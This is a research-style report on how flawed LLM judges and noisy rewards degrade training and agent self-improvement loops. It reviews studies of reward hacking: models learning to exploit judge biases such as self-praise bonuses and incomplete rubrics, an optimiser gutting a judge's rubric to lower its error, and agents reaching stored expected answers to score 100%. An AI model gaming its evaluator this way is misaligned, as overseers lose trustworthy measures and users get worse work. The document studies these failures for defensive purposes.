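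How errors are spread within a group also matters. Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of corrupting 10% of the results, again with Qwen3 8B.

| What each random error reverses | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 |
| All results for all 16 programs | 0.891 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.893 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 |
| One test's result for one program | 0.854 |

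Errors shared by the whole group did less harm than independent errors. If all 16 programs are correct, reversing every result leaves them tied, so GRPO makes no change. If each result instead has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, there is an 81% chance that at least one program looks worse than the others, and training pushes the model away from a correct program. The same error rate can therefore produce a much worse signal when the errors are independent, as they can be when an LLM judge grades attempts separately. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs for each kind of noise, but GLM4 9B, another open model, showed the same pattern.

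Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with real LLM judges, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, about three points below clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 by the end, even as the judge's rewards rose. Both judges passed more than 90% of the correct results. The smaller judge's passes were less often correct, but by then each judge was grading a different model's programs, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from false positives.

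A further experiment, with 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, could not compare the two kinds of error directly, as intended, because of how the researchers added them. A false-negative event turned every pass in a group of 16 programs into a failure, and a false-positive event turned every failure into a pass. If only one of these events happened, all 16 programs had the same result and GRPO learned nothing. Swapping the two rates therefore left the training signal unchanged, apart from the format penalty.

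### Correcting the rewards

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can use arithmetic to correct for some of the harm its errors cause. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this.

The backward correction replaces each reward r with

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J.

For the judge in the two-agent example, a pass becomes (1 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 1.4 and a fail becomes −0.6. Good outputs then earn 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, and bad ones earn 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, just as they would with a perfect judge. The correction requires both error rates, and it becomes unstable when J is small because it divides by J. With J = 0.1, a pass and a fail are ten points apart, so a single wrong verdict has a large effect.

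The forward correction needs only the judge's false-negative rate, which is 0.2 here. It multiplies the usual training update by 0.2 for a pass and by 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for a fail. The average multiplier is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for good outputs and 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.5, or −J, for bad ones. Training therefore makes bad outputs less likely and has no average effect on good ones, so the average update has the same direction as with a perfect judge but half the size. A higher learning rate can offset the smaller size.

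GRPO's usual normalization would cancel the backward correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives corrected rewards of 1.4 and −0.6 the same advantages as uncorrected rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards directly as the advantages.

The same limit applies to choosing between agents. Correcting A's and B's scores with the same pair of error rates can't change which is higher. Using each agent's own rates, A's 64% becomes (0.64 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 60% and B's 62.5% becomes (0.625 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 65%, which restores the true order. A developer needs trusted labels for each agent's outputs, because rates measured on one agent may not apply to the other.

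Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model for a second opinion. Suppose a rule-based checker passes 400 of 1,000 answers, and the language model overturns six of 60 sampled rejections. That suggests that 60 of the 600 rejections are wrong, which gives a false-negative rate of 60 / (400 + 60), or 13%. The estimate assumes that the checker never passes a wrong answer and that the second opinion is right. Both assumptions are reasonable for mathematics, but for the tenant's letter the second opinion would probably have to come from a lawyer.

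Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved training on mathematics problems and nearly matched training with clean rewards, and that the forward correction was more stable under heavy noise. Zhu and Kang, however, found that with half of the answer keys wrong, the forward correction didn't consistently beat ordinary GRPO, even when they gave it the true error rates. On the database queries, models trained with it were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on corrected data.

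The type of error may again explain the difference. Both corrections use the same error rates for every task, so they can adjust the size of the signal but not its direction on a particular task. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is still scored as a failure. But Cai and colleagues also report gains when errors varied in ways that broke their assumptions, so the limits of the method aren't settled. For answer keys, at least, there is better evidence for finding and correcting the wrong ones than for adjusting the rewards.

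### Errors in a skill library

An agent that stores skills instead of changing its weights can also learn from a wrong verdict. Ren, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *FlowEvo*, tested this with an agent that turns successful attempts into reusable programs. The agent worked through 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. Its model, GPT-4o-mini, stayed fixed while it built up a library of these programs.

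Normally, only a successful attempt can become a skill. The researchers reversed 20% of the success and failure labels used to decide which attempts qualify, which gives J = 0.6, and ran the test three times.

| Rule for storing a skill | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The attempt succeeded | 85.6% |
| The attempt succeeded, with 20% of labels reversed | 83.8% |
| No success required | 84.1% |

Neither loss was statistically significant, but the test is less informative than it seems. Dropping the success requirement altogether (last row) lowered performance by only 1.5 points, so the labels contributed little on this benchmark and corrupting them could hardly do much harm.

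The effect of such errors depends on how often the agent succeeds. Without skills, it completed 33.6% of the tasks. At that rate, with 20% of labels reversed, about a third of the attempts labelled as successes would be failures, compared with 4% at a success rate of 85.6%. Errors are therefore most dangerous while the library is new.

Ren and colleagues credit a later check with removing bad skills. The agent sometimes withholds a skill and compares its success rates with and without the skill. If the skill lowers the rate by more than ten percentage points, the agent stops using it. In one run, the agent dropped a skill for moving two objects after succeeding in two of 14 attempts with it and one of three without it. These are too few attempts to show that the skill was harmful, but dropping it was a modest risk because the agent succeeded only 14% of the time with it.

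This check probably helps, but the researchers did not test reversed labels without it, so its contribution is unknown. The paper says the reversals corrupted the decision to store a skill, but the later check apparently still used the true results. A developer with only a noisy judge would have errors at both stages. With J = 0.6, the 19-point difference that led the agent to drop the two-object skill would have shrunk to about 11 points on average, barely enough to trigger the check.

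## How does optimisation exploit a flawed judge?

A judge's error rates describe its verdicts on a typical batch of outputs, but an improvement loop keeps only the highest-scoring ones. An output can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrated it, so choosing by score selects for the judge's errors as well as for quality, even when those errors are purely random.

### The best of 16 letters

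Suppose an agent writes 16 versions of the tenant's letter and a judge scores each one. True quality is normally distributed across letters, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the letter's true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. On average, the highest-scoring letter has a score of about 2.5 and a true quality of about 1.25, so half of its apparent advantage is error.

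When quality and error are both normal with an average of 0, the general rule is

expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

The two variances are equal here, so on average half of any score reflects real quality. If the errors had half the standard deviation, that share would be 80%.

If the agent writes 100 letters instead, the winner has a score of about 3.5 and a true quality of about 1.8. Choosing from more letters still produces a better one, although the score overstates its quality by more than before. A perfect judge would have found a letter with a quality of about 1.8 among 16 and 2.5 among 100, so this judge achieves 71% of the possible gain in both cases.

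### When more selection makes the result worse

Now suppose that one letter in 100 includes a claim that a solicitor has checked it, and that the judge gives every such letter a 10. The claim is unrelated to the letter's quality, and the judge scores all other letters as before.

| Letters to choose from | Winner's score, noise only | Winner's quality, noise only | Winner's score, with the flaw | Winner's quality, with the flaw |
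|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

With the flaw, true quality is highest when the developer chooses from about 20 to 25 letters. With more letters, true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Among 1,000 letters, at least one almost certainly contains the assurance. The judge's scores don't distinguish between letters that contain it, so the developer ends up with one of average quality.

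The assurance is a simple example of a heavy-tailed error. Very large errors of this kind are rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution. If such errors are independent of quality, and quality is not heavy-tailed, the very highest scores consist almost entirely of error, so the winner's true quality falls back towards the average. It falls below the average only if the outputs the judge overrates are worse than the rest, as they would be if the agent wrote the assurance instead of actual advice.

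Choosing among finished letters doesn't change how often the model writes the assurance, but training makes it more common. About 15% of groups of 16 letters contain at least one letter with the assurance. If there is just one, and the judge overrates it, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.4, close to the highest possible in a group of that size. The next version of the model will write the assurance more often, so more groups will contain it, and writing it can become a habit.

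### Over-optimisation and its formula

Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so far that its score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the measurement that most later work builds on. Because human labels were too expensive, the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its score as true quality. It trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher. It then optimised answers against the small models and tracked the large model's score.

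In best-of-n selection, the judge picks the top answer out of n. True quality followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

R is the gain in true quality over an unselected answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's usual output. The constants α and β both depend on the judge. α sets how quickly selection improves quality at first, and β sets how quickly the judge's flaws reduce the gain.

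Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), but half that distance already gives 75% of the peak gain. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at about 150 candidates, while six candidates give 75% of the gain and 16 give 90%. Quality then falls slowly as more candidates are added, and the gain disappears only at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions with 60,000.

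For reinforcement learning, the fitted formula was instead R = d(α − β ln d). Training moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection did. The usual penalty for such movement had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in quality, because quality would then keep rising with the score, as it does for the 16 letters without the flaw. They attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from the judge's training data. A judge may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers, and keep rewarding length when answers are far too long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a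 separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality.

How far selection can usefully go also depends on how much data the judge learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true quality. They trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then let each judge choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Their theory gives a limit on the true gain:

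gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising K helps only until it reaches the second term. After that, the judge doesn't know enough to justify more selection. For best-of-n, KL is roughly ln n − 1, so the useful number of candidates grows about in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

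The gain grows far more slowly. In the experiments, the highest true gain rose in line with the square root of ln M, which increases by only 40% when M, the number of comparisons, goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest judge, a curve based on ln M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

### Rubrics graded by a language model

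These judges were reward models, but over-optimisation also occurs when an LLM judge grades answers against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. It compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the answers but was not used in training.

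The exploitation rate in the table is the share of newly passed criteria that all three panel members rejected. A criterion is newly passed if the judge marked it as failed at the previous checkpoint and as passed at the current one, so the rate measures what the model has learned since then.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
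| Wrong passes among all verdicts before training, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain | Rose until the end |

By the end of the medical run, at least 65% of the weak judge's new passes were wrong according to the panel, even though its agreement rate of 83% might seem usable. The percentages before and during training cover different sets of criteria, so the rise during training is better evidence than a comparison between the two. That rise fits the earlier concern that a judge's false-positive rate can increase during training.

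The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose a rubric for the tenant's letter requires the deadline and the penalty for missing it. A judge might pass a letter that gives only the deadline, infer a penalty the letter never mentions, or accept a letter that only discusses deadlines in general. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were similar for both and barely changed during training.

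In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked more closely when a stronger judge's scores start to fall. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded answers to questions from separate benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on hard medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On research questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

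Strictness alone can't explain why the scores rose and then fell, because a stricter judge would have given lower scores throughout. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge could still have errors that change with the model's style.

They tried to reduce the exploitation by removing a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no trick earned a reward every time. They scored all 16 attempts at a question on the same criteria to keep the scores comparable. With about half of the criteria removed, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on research questions over the last 200 steps was 57.4% instead of 50.4%, but its score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary run near step 200 would have produced a better model than 600 steps with this protection, though a developer would have needed the stronger judge to know when to stop.

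### Satisfying an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

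The rubrics' contents offer a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to factual accuracy and things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in a good answer is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is only correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with a rebalanced rubric. Double Ratchet's skills also exploited a report rubric.

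It is also unclear how much worse the trained model was. The same training run raised its score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by doctors, and the panel that rated its answers poorly was made up of language models. Readers with medical training might give completeness more weight than the panel did, but they would be unlikely to accept more false claims.

### Why some flaws are easier to exploit

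Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a judge to see which ones a model would learn to exploit during training. The reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had one of four features: particular words, a special format, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. They tested each bonus separately on two datasets, for a total of eight training runs of Qwen3-4B.

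The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. On the instruction-following dataset, it began exploiting particular words at step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. The more closely a feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, the earlier the model exploited it. If good answers contain a feature slightly more often than bad ones, training that rewards good answers also makes the feature more common, and the model soon collects the bonus regularly. Self-praise was less common in good answers, so ordinary training discouraged it at first.

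Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread quickly. The exception was the special format, which Qwen3-4B produced correctly only 66% of the time even when told to use it. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the feature was too rare for the model to find in the time available. A run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge has no exploitable flaw, because the model might still find one with longer training.

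The damage also varied with the bonus. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the score to 36.1, while training with bonuses for words or blessings gave 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the starting point. A model can therefore exploit its judge and still improve a little, so a developer who checks only for improvement would miss that the exploitation made the improvement smaller.

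### Failures in production

In these experiments, researchers could compare the judge with a better measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running improvement loops in production for contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. The loops rewrote instructions, not the model's weights. Wahi recorded eleven kinds of failure and sorted them into four classes.

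| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | The judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that silently discarded errors, and called its error handling defensive |
| Harness and metric failures | A correct answer arrived in an unexpected format and crashed the scoring program |
| Errors in the reference labels | A faulty import marked contract violations as compliant |
| Reward hacking | Explanations full of the judge's preferred terms raised a pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent found no more defects |

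One loop was meant to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. An optimiser, also a language model, rewrote the judge's instructions and kept the version whose ratings were closest to the reference ratings. At one point it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the scoring program filled in a default of 3 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the placeholder until a person noticed.

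Suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 4, 4, 2 and 5. The judge is wrong by 1.25 points on average. Answering 3 every time would be wrong by only 0.5 points on average, although it gives no information about which program is better.

In another case, the software that imported human reviews marked a contract as compliant whenever the review lacked a certain piece of text, even if the reviewer had described a violation. One contract marked this way lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm, so the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions. This change raised the agent's score but left it unable to catch a real fault.

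In the third case, agents scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract tasks when they could reach stored results containing the expected answers. Without that access, agents with the same instructions scored 68.1%, or 32 tasks. Across six suites where agents could reach such results, every score was 100%, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% without access.

None of these three cases depended on a mistaken opinion by the judge. The faults lay in a default value, a label and access to files. A developer who replaced the judge with a better model would have had the same problems, because an optimiser responds to everything that affects the score. (Wahi's safeguards belong with the question of how to measure real improvement.)

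Wahi also tried to improve the code judge with hand-picked changes to its instructions. Four successive revisions, including stricter definitions and caps on scores for serious defects, never raised exact agreement with the reference ratings above the initial 46.3%, and it fell as low as 42.6%. The only change that helped was making the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised agreement to 51.9%.

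The plateau is more convincing than the final gain. With 54 code repositories, 46.3% is 25 matches and 51.9% is 28, so the improvement over the starting point is three repositories in a single run. Experts had rated only 15 of the 54, and a model tuned to their ratings had labelled the rest. Most of the ten suites had fewer than 20 cases, and all the agents and judges came from one model family. The study is good evidence that these failures occur, but it can't show how often they do.

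### Where the turn comes

Judges are still useful despite these failures. Wahi calls them the only scalable option for evaluating meaning, and moderate optimisation against a judge often helps. In both rubric studies, the early gains also appeared on outside measures. Even the medical model trained against the weak judge kept three quarters of its peak gain on HealthBench at the end of training. On Wahi's largest suite, one optimisation run improved results by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases it used and by 10.5 on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is encouraging, but it represents only two cases.

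The evidence doesn't support a general rule for when to stop training. Two studies that used GPT-4o-mini as the judge found that scores peaked between steps 200 and 240, but how much a model changes per step depends on the model and settings. With the stronger judge, HealthBench scores had not started to fall by the end of training. The decline seems to start later when the judge is more accurate or has learned from more data, and sooner when its flaws involve features that good answers already share. Best-of-n selection should be safer than training at first, because it can't make a rare trick more common.

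Developers cannot detect exploitation from the judge's own score. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that score was highest at or next to the last checkpoint, including the runs in which the panel's score had already peaked. A developer who stops training when the judge's score stops rising will therefore stop too late. Training on user approval has shown the same problem when the judge is a crowd of users.

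## Why can a loop get worse when nothing games the judge?

An agent can get worse without exploiting any flaw in its judge if it draws the wrong lesson from a correct verdict. Suppose an agent writes a letter to recover a tenant's deposit and cites a deadline that doesn't apply, but the landlord pays without checking. It is correct to judge the letter a success, but if the agent stores the deadline as a lesson, its later letters will repeat the mistake, and any that succeed will seem to confirm the lesson.

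Most of the evidence for this kind of decline comes from tasks with a ground-truth checker, such as software tests. The agents in those tasks had better feedback than they would have had without one, and some still got worse.

### How a wrong lesson spreads

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web-browsing tasks. Some of the tasks require the distance between two places. The map website did not always load in time, so the agent estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over a sphere. A road route is usually longer, but the estimate was occasionally close enough to pass. The agent stored the formula as a useful strategy and then used it instead of the website's route finder. The earlier the formula entered the agent's memory, the more often the agent retrieved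 it on later tasks.

An early mistake matters more than a later one because it has more time to spread. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in every 100 tasks an agent stores two new wrong lessons, plus one more for every two already in memory, because existing wrong lessons lead to new ones. After 400 tasks, it has about 16 wrong lessons, compared with eight if they did not spread. Each wrong lesson from the first 100 tasks accounts for an average of 3.4 of these, including itself. One lucky guess near the start can therefore leave two runs of the same agent with very different memories. If the agent also removed three quarters of its existing wrong lessons every 100 tasks, the number would level off at eight.

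### Variation between runs and the order of tasks

Ye and colleagues tested two published memory systems. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful attempts into step-by-step procedures and puts all of them in the agent's prompt. ReasoningBank also learns from failures, and it retrieves only the relevant lessons. GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the memories. The researchers told the model whether each attempt had really succeeded instead of using an LLM judge, whose verdicts they had found too noisy. They ran each test three times.

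On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across 24 comparisons of runs with and without memory, covering two memory systems on 12 groups of tasks from three benchmarks, the standard deviation between runs rose in 17 and fell in five. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but if memory made no difference, rises and falls should have been about equally common.

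Memory also helped a strong agent much less than it had helped weaker ones. In its original paper, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks. GPT-5-mini, with a better harness, reached 55.3% without any memory, also on 684 tasks. On the full benchmark, ReasoningBank raised GPT-5-mini's score from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant, and Agent Workflow Memory lowered it to 54.1%.

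Even these results depended on the benchmark's default order, which runs roughly from easy tasks to hard ones. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena tasks, the score fell to 49.8% with ReasoningBank and 49.1% with Agent Workflow Memory. Over two random orders, ReasoningBank averaged 4.5 points below the agent without memory. An agent without memory treats each task separately, so the order shouldn't affect it. Starting with easy tasks probably helps an agent with memory because it succeeds more often early on and so begins with sounder lessons, although the experiment did not isolate this cause. On VisualWebArena, which adds images, shuffling harmed Agent Workflow Memory but had less effect on ReasoningBank.

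Real users' requests rarely arrive in order of difficulty, so memory that slightly improves an agent's performance on a benchmark ordered by difficulty may make the agent perform worse in practice.

### Lessons that don't fit the task

Ye and colleagues read the stored memories and concluded that underspecification was one likely cause of the decline. The model that wrote the memories did not know important facts about the environment or about what each task required.

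For example, it often recommended using an API, a way for programs to request data directly, although the agent could only use a browser. It also recommended asking the user for confirmation. That is usually good advice, but the test had no user to answer, so an agent that followed it could wait until its time ran out.

Ambiguous requests caused similar problems. One task mentioned jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) and asked the agent to show something that could help. The intended answer was a product on a shopping website, such as a mouth guard, but the agent advised the user to see a dentist. The agent was correctly told that it had failed, but not why, and when it reflected on the failure, it stored a lesson about gathering patient details before giving medical guidance. In other cases, bugs in the benchmark's grader caused correct answers to be marked wrong, and the agent invented lessons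 to explain these failures too.

The researchers then gave the memory writer three kinds of extra information:

- the grading criteria and the result for each one
- a record of which clicks and other actions had failed
- a description of what a useful memory should contain, with a warning against APIs and requests for confirmation.

Each addition helped a little, and together they raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7% on the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points on the second. Ye and colleagues calculate that this closed 31% of the gap that shuffling had opened, but the agent still did worse than without memory. A developer without a ground-truth checker could supply the failed actions and the better instructions, but the grading criteria are harder because they contain information about the correct answers.

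### Adding experience without selecting it

More experience can also make an agent worse when the records are poorly chosen. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods of improving a harness, including RHO, using 40 to 200 practice tasks from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a set of software tasks graded by tests. None improved consistently with more tasks. With one method, AHE, the final harness passed 63.0% of the test tasks after 80 practice tasks but 57.7% after 200.

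An LLM judge then ranked the records of 160 attempts by how useful they seemed. A harness based on the top 40 records scored 3.4 points higher than one based on all 160, and 5.4 points higher than one based on the bottom 40. A harness based on 40 records chosen at random from a pool of 80 scored 1.3 points lower than one based on the whole pool, so using fewer records was not enough by itself.

The researchers' own method ranks the records by quality and variety, then writes four candidate harnesses, one each from the top quarter, the top half, the top three quarters and all of the records. It compares the candidates on the same tasks and drops the weakest early. The old harness stays unless a candidate beats it. With this method, the pass rate rose from 64.3% with 40 practice tasks to 68.3% with 200. But the final choice relied on test results, so an LLM judge might not choose as well.

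The damage can be greater when a skill acts automatically. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) stores each skill as a short program that checks whether the skill applies to the current situation and, if so, changes the agent's next action or adds a warning. For example, if the agent tries to answer before reading any source, a skill can make it read one first.

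During training, the system writes new skills from the agent's recent failures. It then checks that each skill's program runs on sample situations, and a teacher model reviews the skill's trigger, action and likely usefulness. The researchers removed these checks to see how this affected the agent's accuracy on web-search questions.

| How the skill library grew | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No new skills | 59.3% |
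| New skills, both checks | 60.3% |
| New skills, program check only | 48.8% |
| New skills, teacher review only | 47.2% |
| New skills, no checks | 36.3% |

Compared with adding no new skills, adding them with both checks raised accuracy by one point, and adding them without the checks lowered it by 23 points. The figures have no error ranges, but the 24-point difference between using both checks and using neither is too large to dismiss easily. A developer who can't check new skills well would probably do better to keep the library fixed.

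How the answers were graded is less clear than in the other studies. The questions have known answers, but Liu, Ming and colleagues mention GPT-4o as a judge in a sentence that may refer only to their mathematics tasks.

### Retiring skills that fail

A library also needs a way to remove skills that looked useful when the agent added them. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "library drift" for a library's gradual decline through unchecked growth, duplication or premature removal. The paper's system, also named Ratchet, uses Claude Opus 4.7 with fixed weights for every role.

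1. The agent attempts 40 held-out programming tasks, which measure its progress.
2. It attempts 60 training tasks. On both sets, a router chooses one skill or none for each task, and software tests grade the result.
3. A critic labels the cause of each training failure.
4. If at least three recent failures share a cause, the model writes a skill to prevent it. It can add up to two skills per round.
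5. The system retires skills with poor records. It also removes the lowest-scoring skill whenever a new one would bring the number of active skills above 50.

The retirement rule gives each skill a score,

score = (successes − failures) / trials,

and retires the skill if its score is −0.1 or lower after at least 100 trials.

Across three runs of 100 rounds, the average pass rate on the held-out tasks rose by 0.328 between the first ten rounds and the last ten, to 0.584. In a control where the router never chose a skill, it rose by 0.002. A long decline on the held-out tasks could trigger a return to an earlier library, so they were not completely separate from the loop, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gain. Without a fixed guide to writing skills, the gain fell to 0.187.

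The researchers then tried a harsher rule that retired a skill after only 20 trials if its score was zero or lower. The pass rate fell by 0.019 over the run, and only two skills were still active at the end. Zhang, Cui and colleagues conclude that harsh retirement was actively harmful. But the drop is less than one task in 40, so the clearer finding is that removing skills on little evidence lost nearly all of the possible gain.

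None of the experiments removed the cap or the retirement rule. Doubling the cap to 100 gave an average gain of 0.317, close to the original result but with more variation between runs. Zhang, Cui and colleagues describe the control as an example of library drift, but its agent never used the skills it wrote. Ratchet therefore shows that a library can grow usefully under these rules, but the unchecked skill programs are better evidence that a library without rules can do harm.

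### How far performance can fall

Zhang, Cui and colleagues also derive a limit on how much Ratchet can lower the agent's performance:

expected pass rate ≥ pass rate without skills − (τ + ε) − Cδ.

Here τ is the size of the retirement threshold (0.1), C is the cap on active skills (50), and δ is the chance that the estimate of any one skill's effect is off by more than ε. If all the estimates are within ε, each surviving skill lowers the pass rate by at most τ + ε. The last term allows for the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than ε. Without a cap or a threshold, the formula gives no limit.

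With the researchers' values, ε is about 0.20 and Cδ is 0.05, so the pass rate could fall by up to 0.35. In the main experiment, the agent started at about 0.26, so the lower limit is below zero and offers no protection. In a second experiment, on harder software tasks, the agent started at 0.65, so the limit would allow a fall to 0.30. The measured pass rate peaked at 0.87, although the best of 20 rounds tends to overstate the improvement.

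The proof assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same and that the agent performs as usual when the router chooses no skill. It also assumes that a skill's score is an unbiased estimate of how much the skill changes the pass rate. The printed retirement rule doesn't meet this last assumption, because it compares a skill's successes with its failures instead of comparing results with and without the skill. The score is twice the pass rate minus one, and the rule retires any skill with a pass rate of 45% or lower. It therefore retires a skill that raises the pass rate on hard tasks from 20% to 40% (a score of −0.2) but keeps one that lowers the pass rate on easy tasks from 90% to 50% (a score of zero).

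### When the judge passes failures

Ratchet used software tests to count successes and failures. On a task without a ground-truth checker, an LLM judge would have to provide those counts, and the retirement rule could stop working.

Suppose a skill always fails, and the judge passes a share f of failed attempts. The skill's average score is then

f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1.

A skill that never works has an average score of −0.1, the cutoff for retirement, when the judge passes 45% of its failures (f = 45%). If the judge passes 40%, the average is −0.2 and the rule should retire the skill. At 50% the average is zero, so the skill stays. A run of failing verdicts could still remove it early, but more trials bring the score closer to zero and make removal less likely. When f is above 45%, no amount of testing can be relied on to retire a skill that never works.

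The judge's errors also change the treatment of other skills. In the long run, the rule retires a skill if its true success rate is at most

(0.45 − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

| Judge | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed | Rule retires skills that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 45% of the time or less |
| Lax | 90% | 30% | 25% of the time or less |
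| Very lax | 90% | 50% | Never retires any |
| Strict | 50% | 0% | 90% of the time or less |

The strict judge passes no bad outputs, but it would remove nearly all useful skills from the library, much as harsh retirement did. Randomly reversing 20% of verdicts, as in the FlowEvo experiment, would lower the cut-off only from 45% to 42%.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues do not analyse a judge that passes failures. They acknowledge that the critic's errors can turn into lasting skills, but the critic explains failures that the tests have already identified. Their limit on how much performance can decline doesn't cover errors in the verdicts, because a biased judge biases the estimate of each skill's effect.

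Comparing results with and without a skill, as FlowEvo does, would be safer. Suppose an agent succeeds on 26% of attempts without a skill and none with it. The very lax judge would pass about 60% of attempts without the skill and 50% with it, a visible drop of about ten points. This comparison works as long as the skill doesn't change the judge's error rates.

### When training changes the weights

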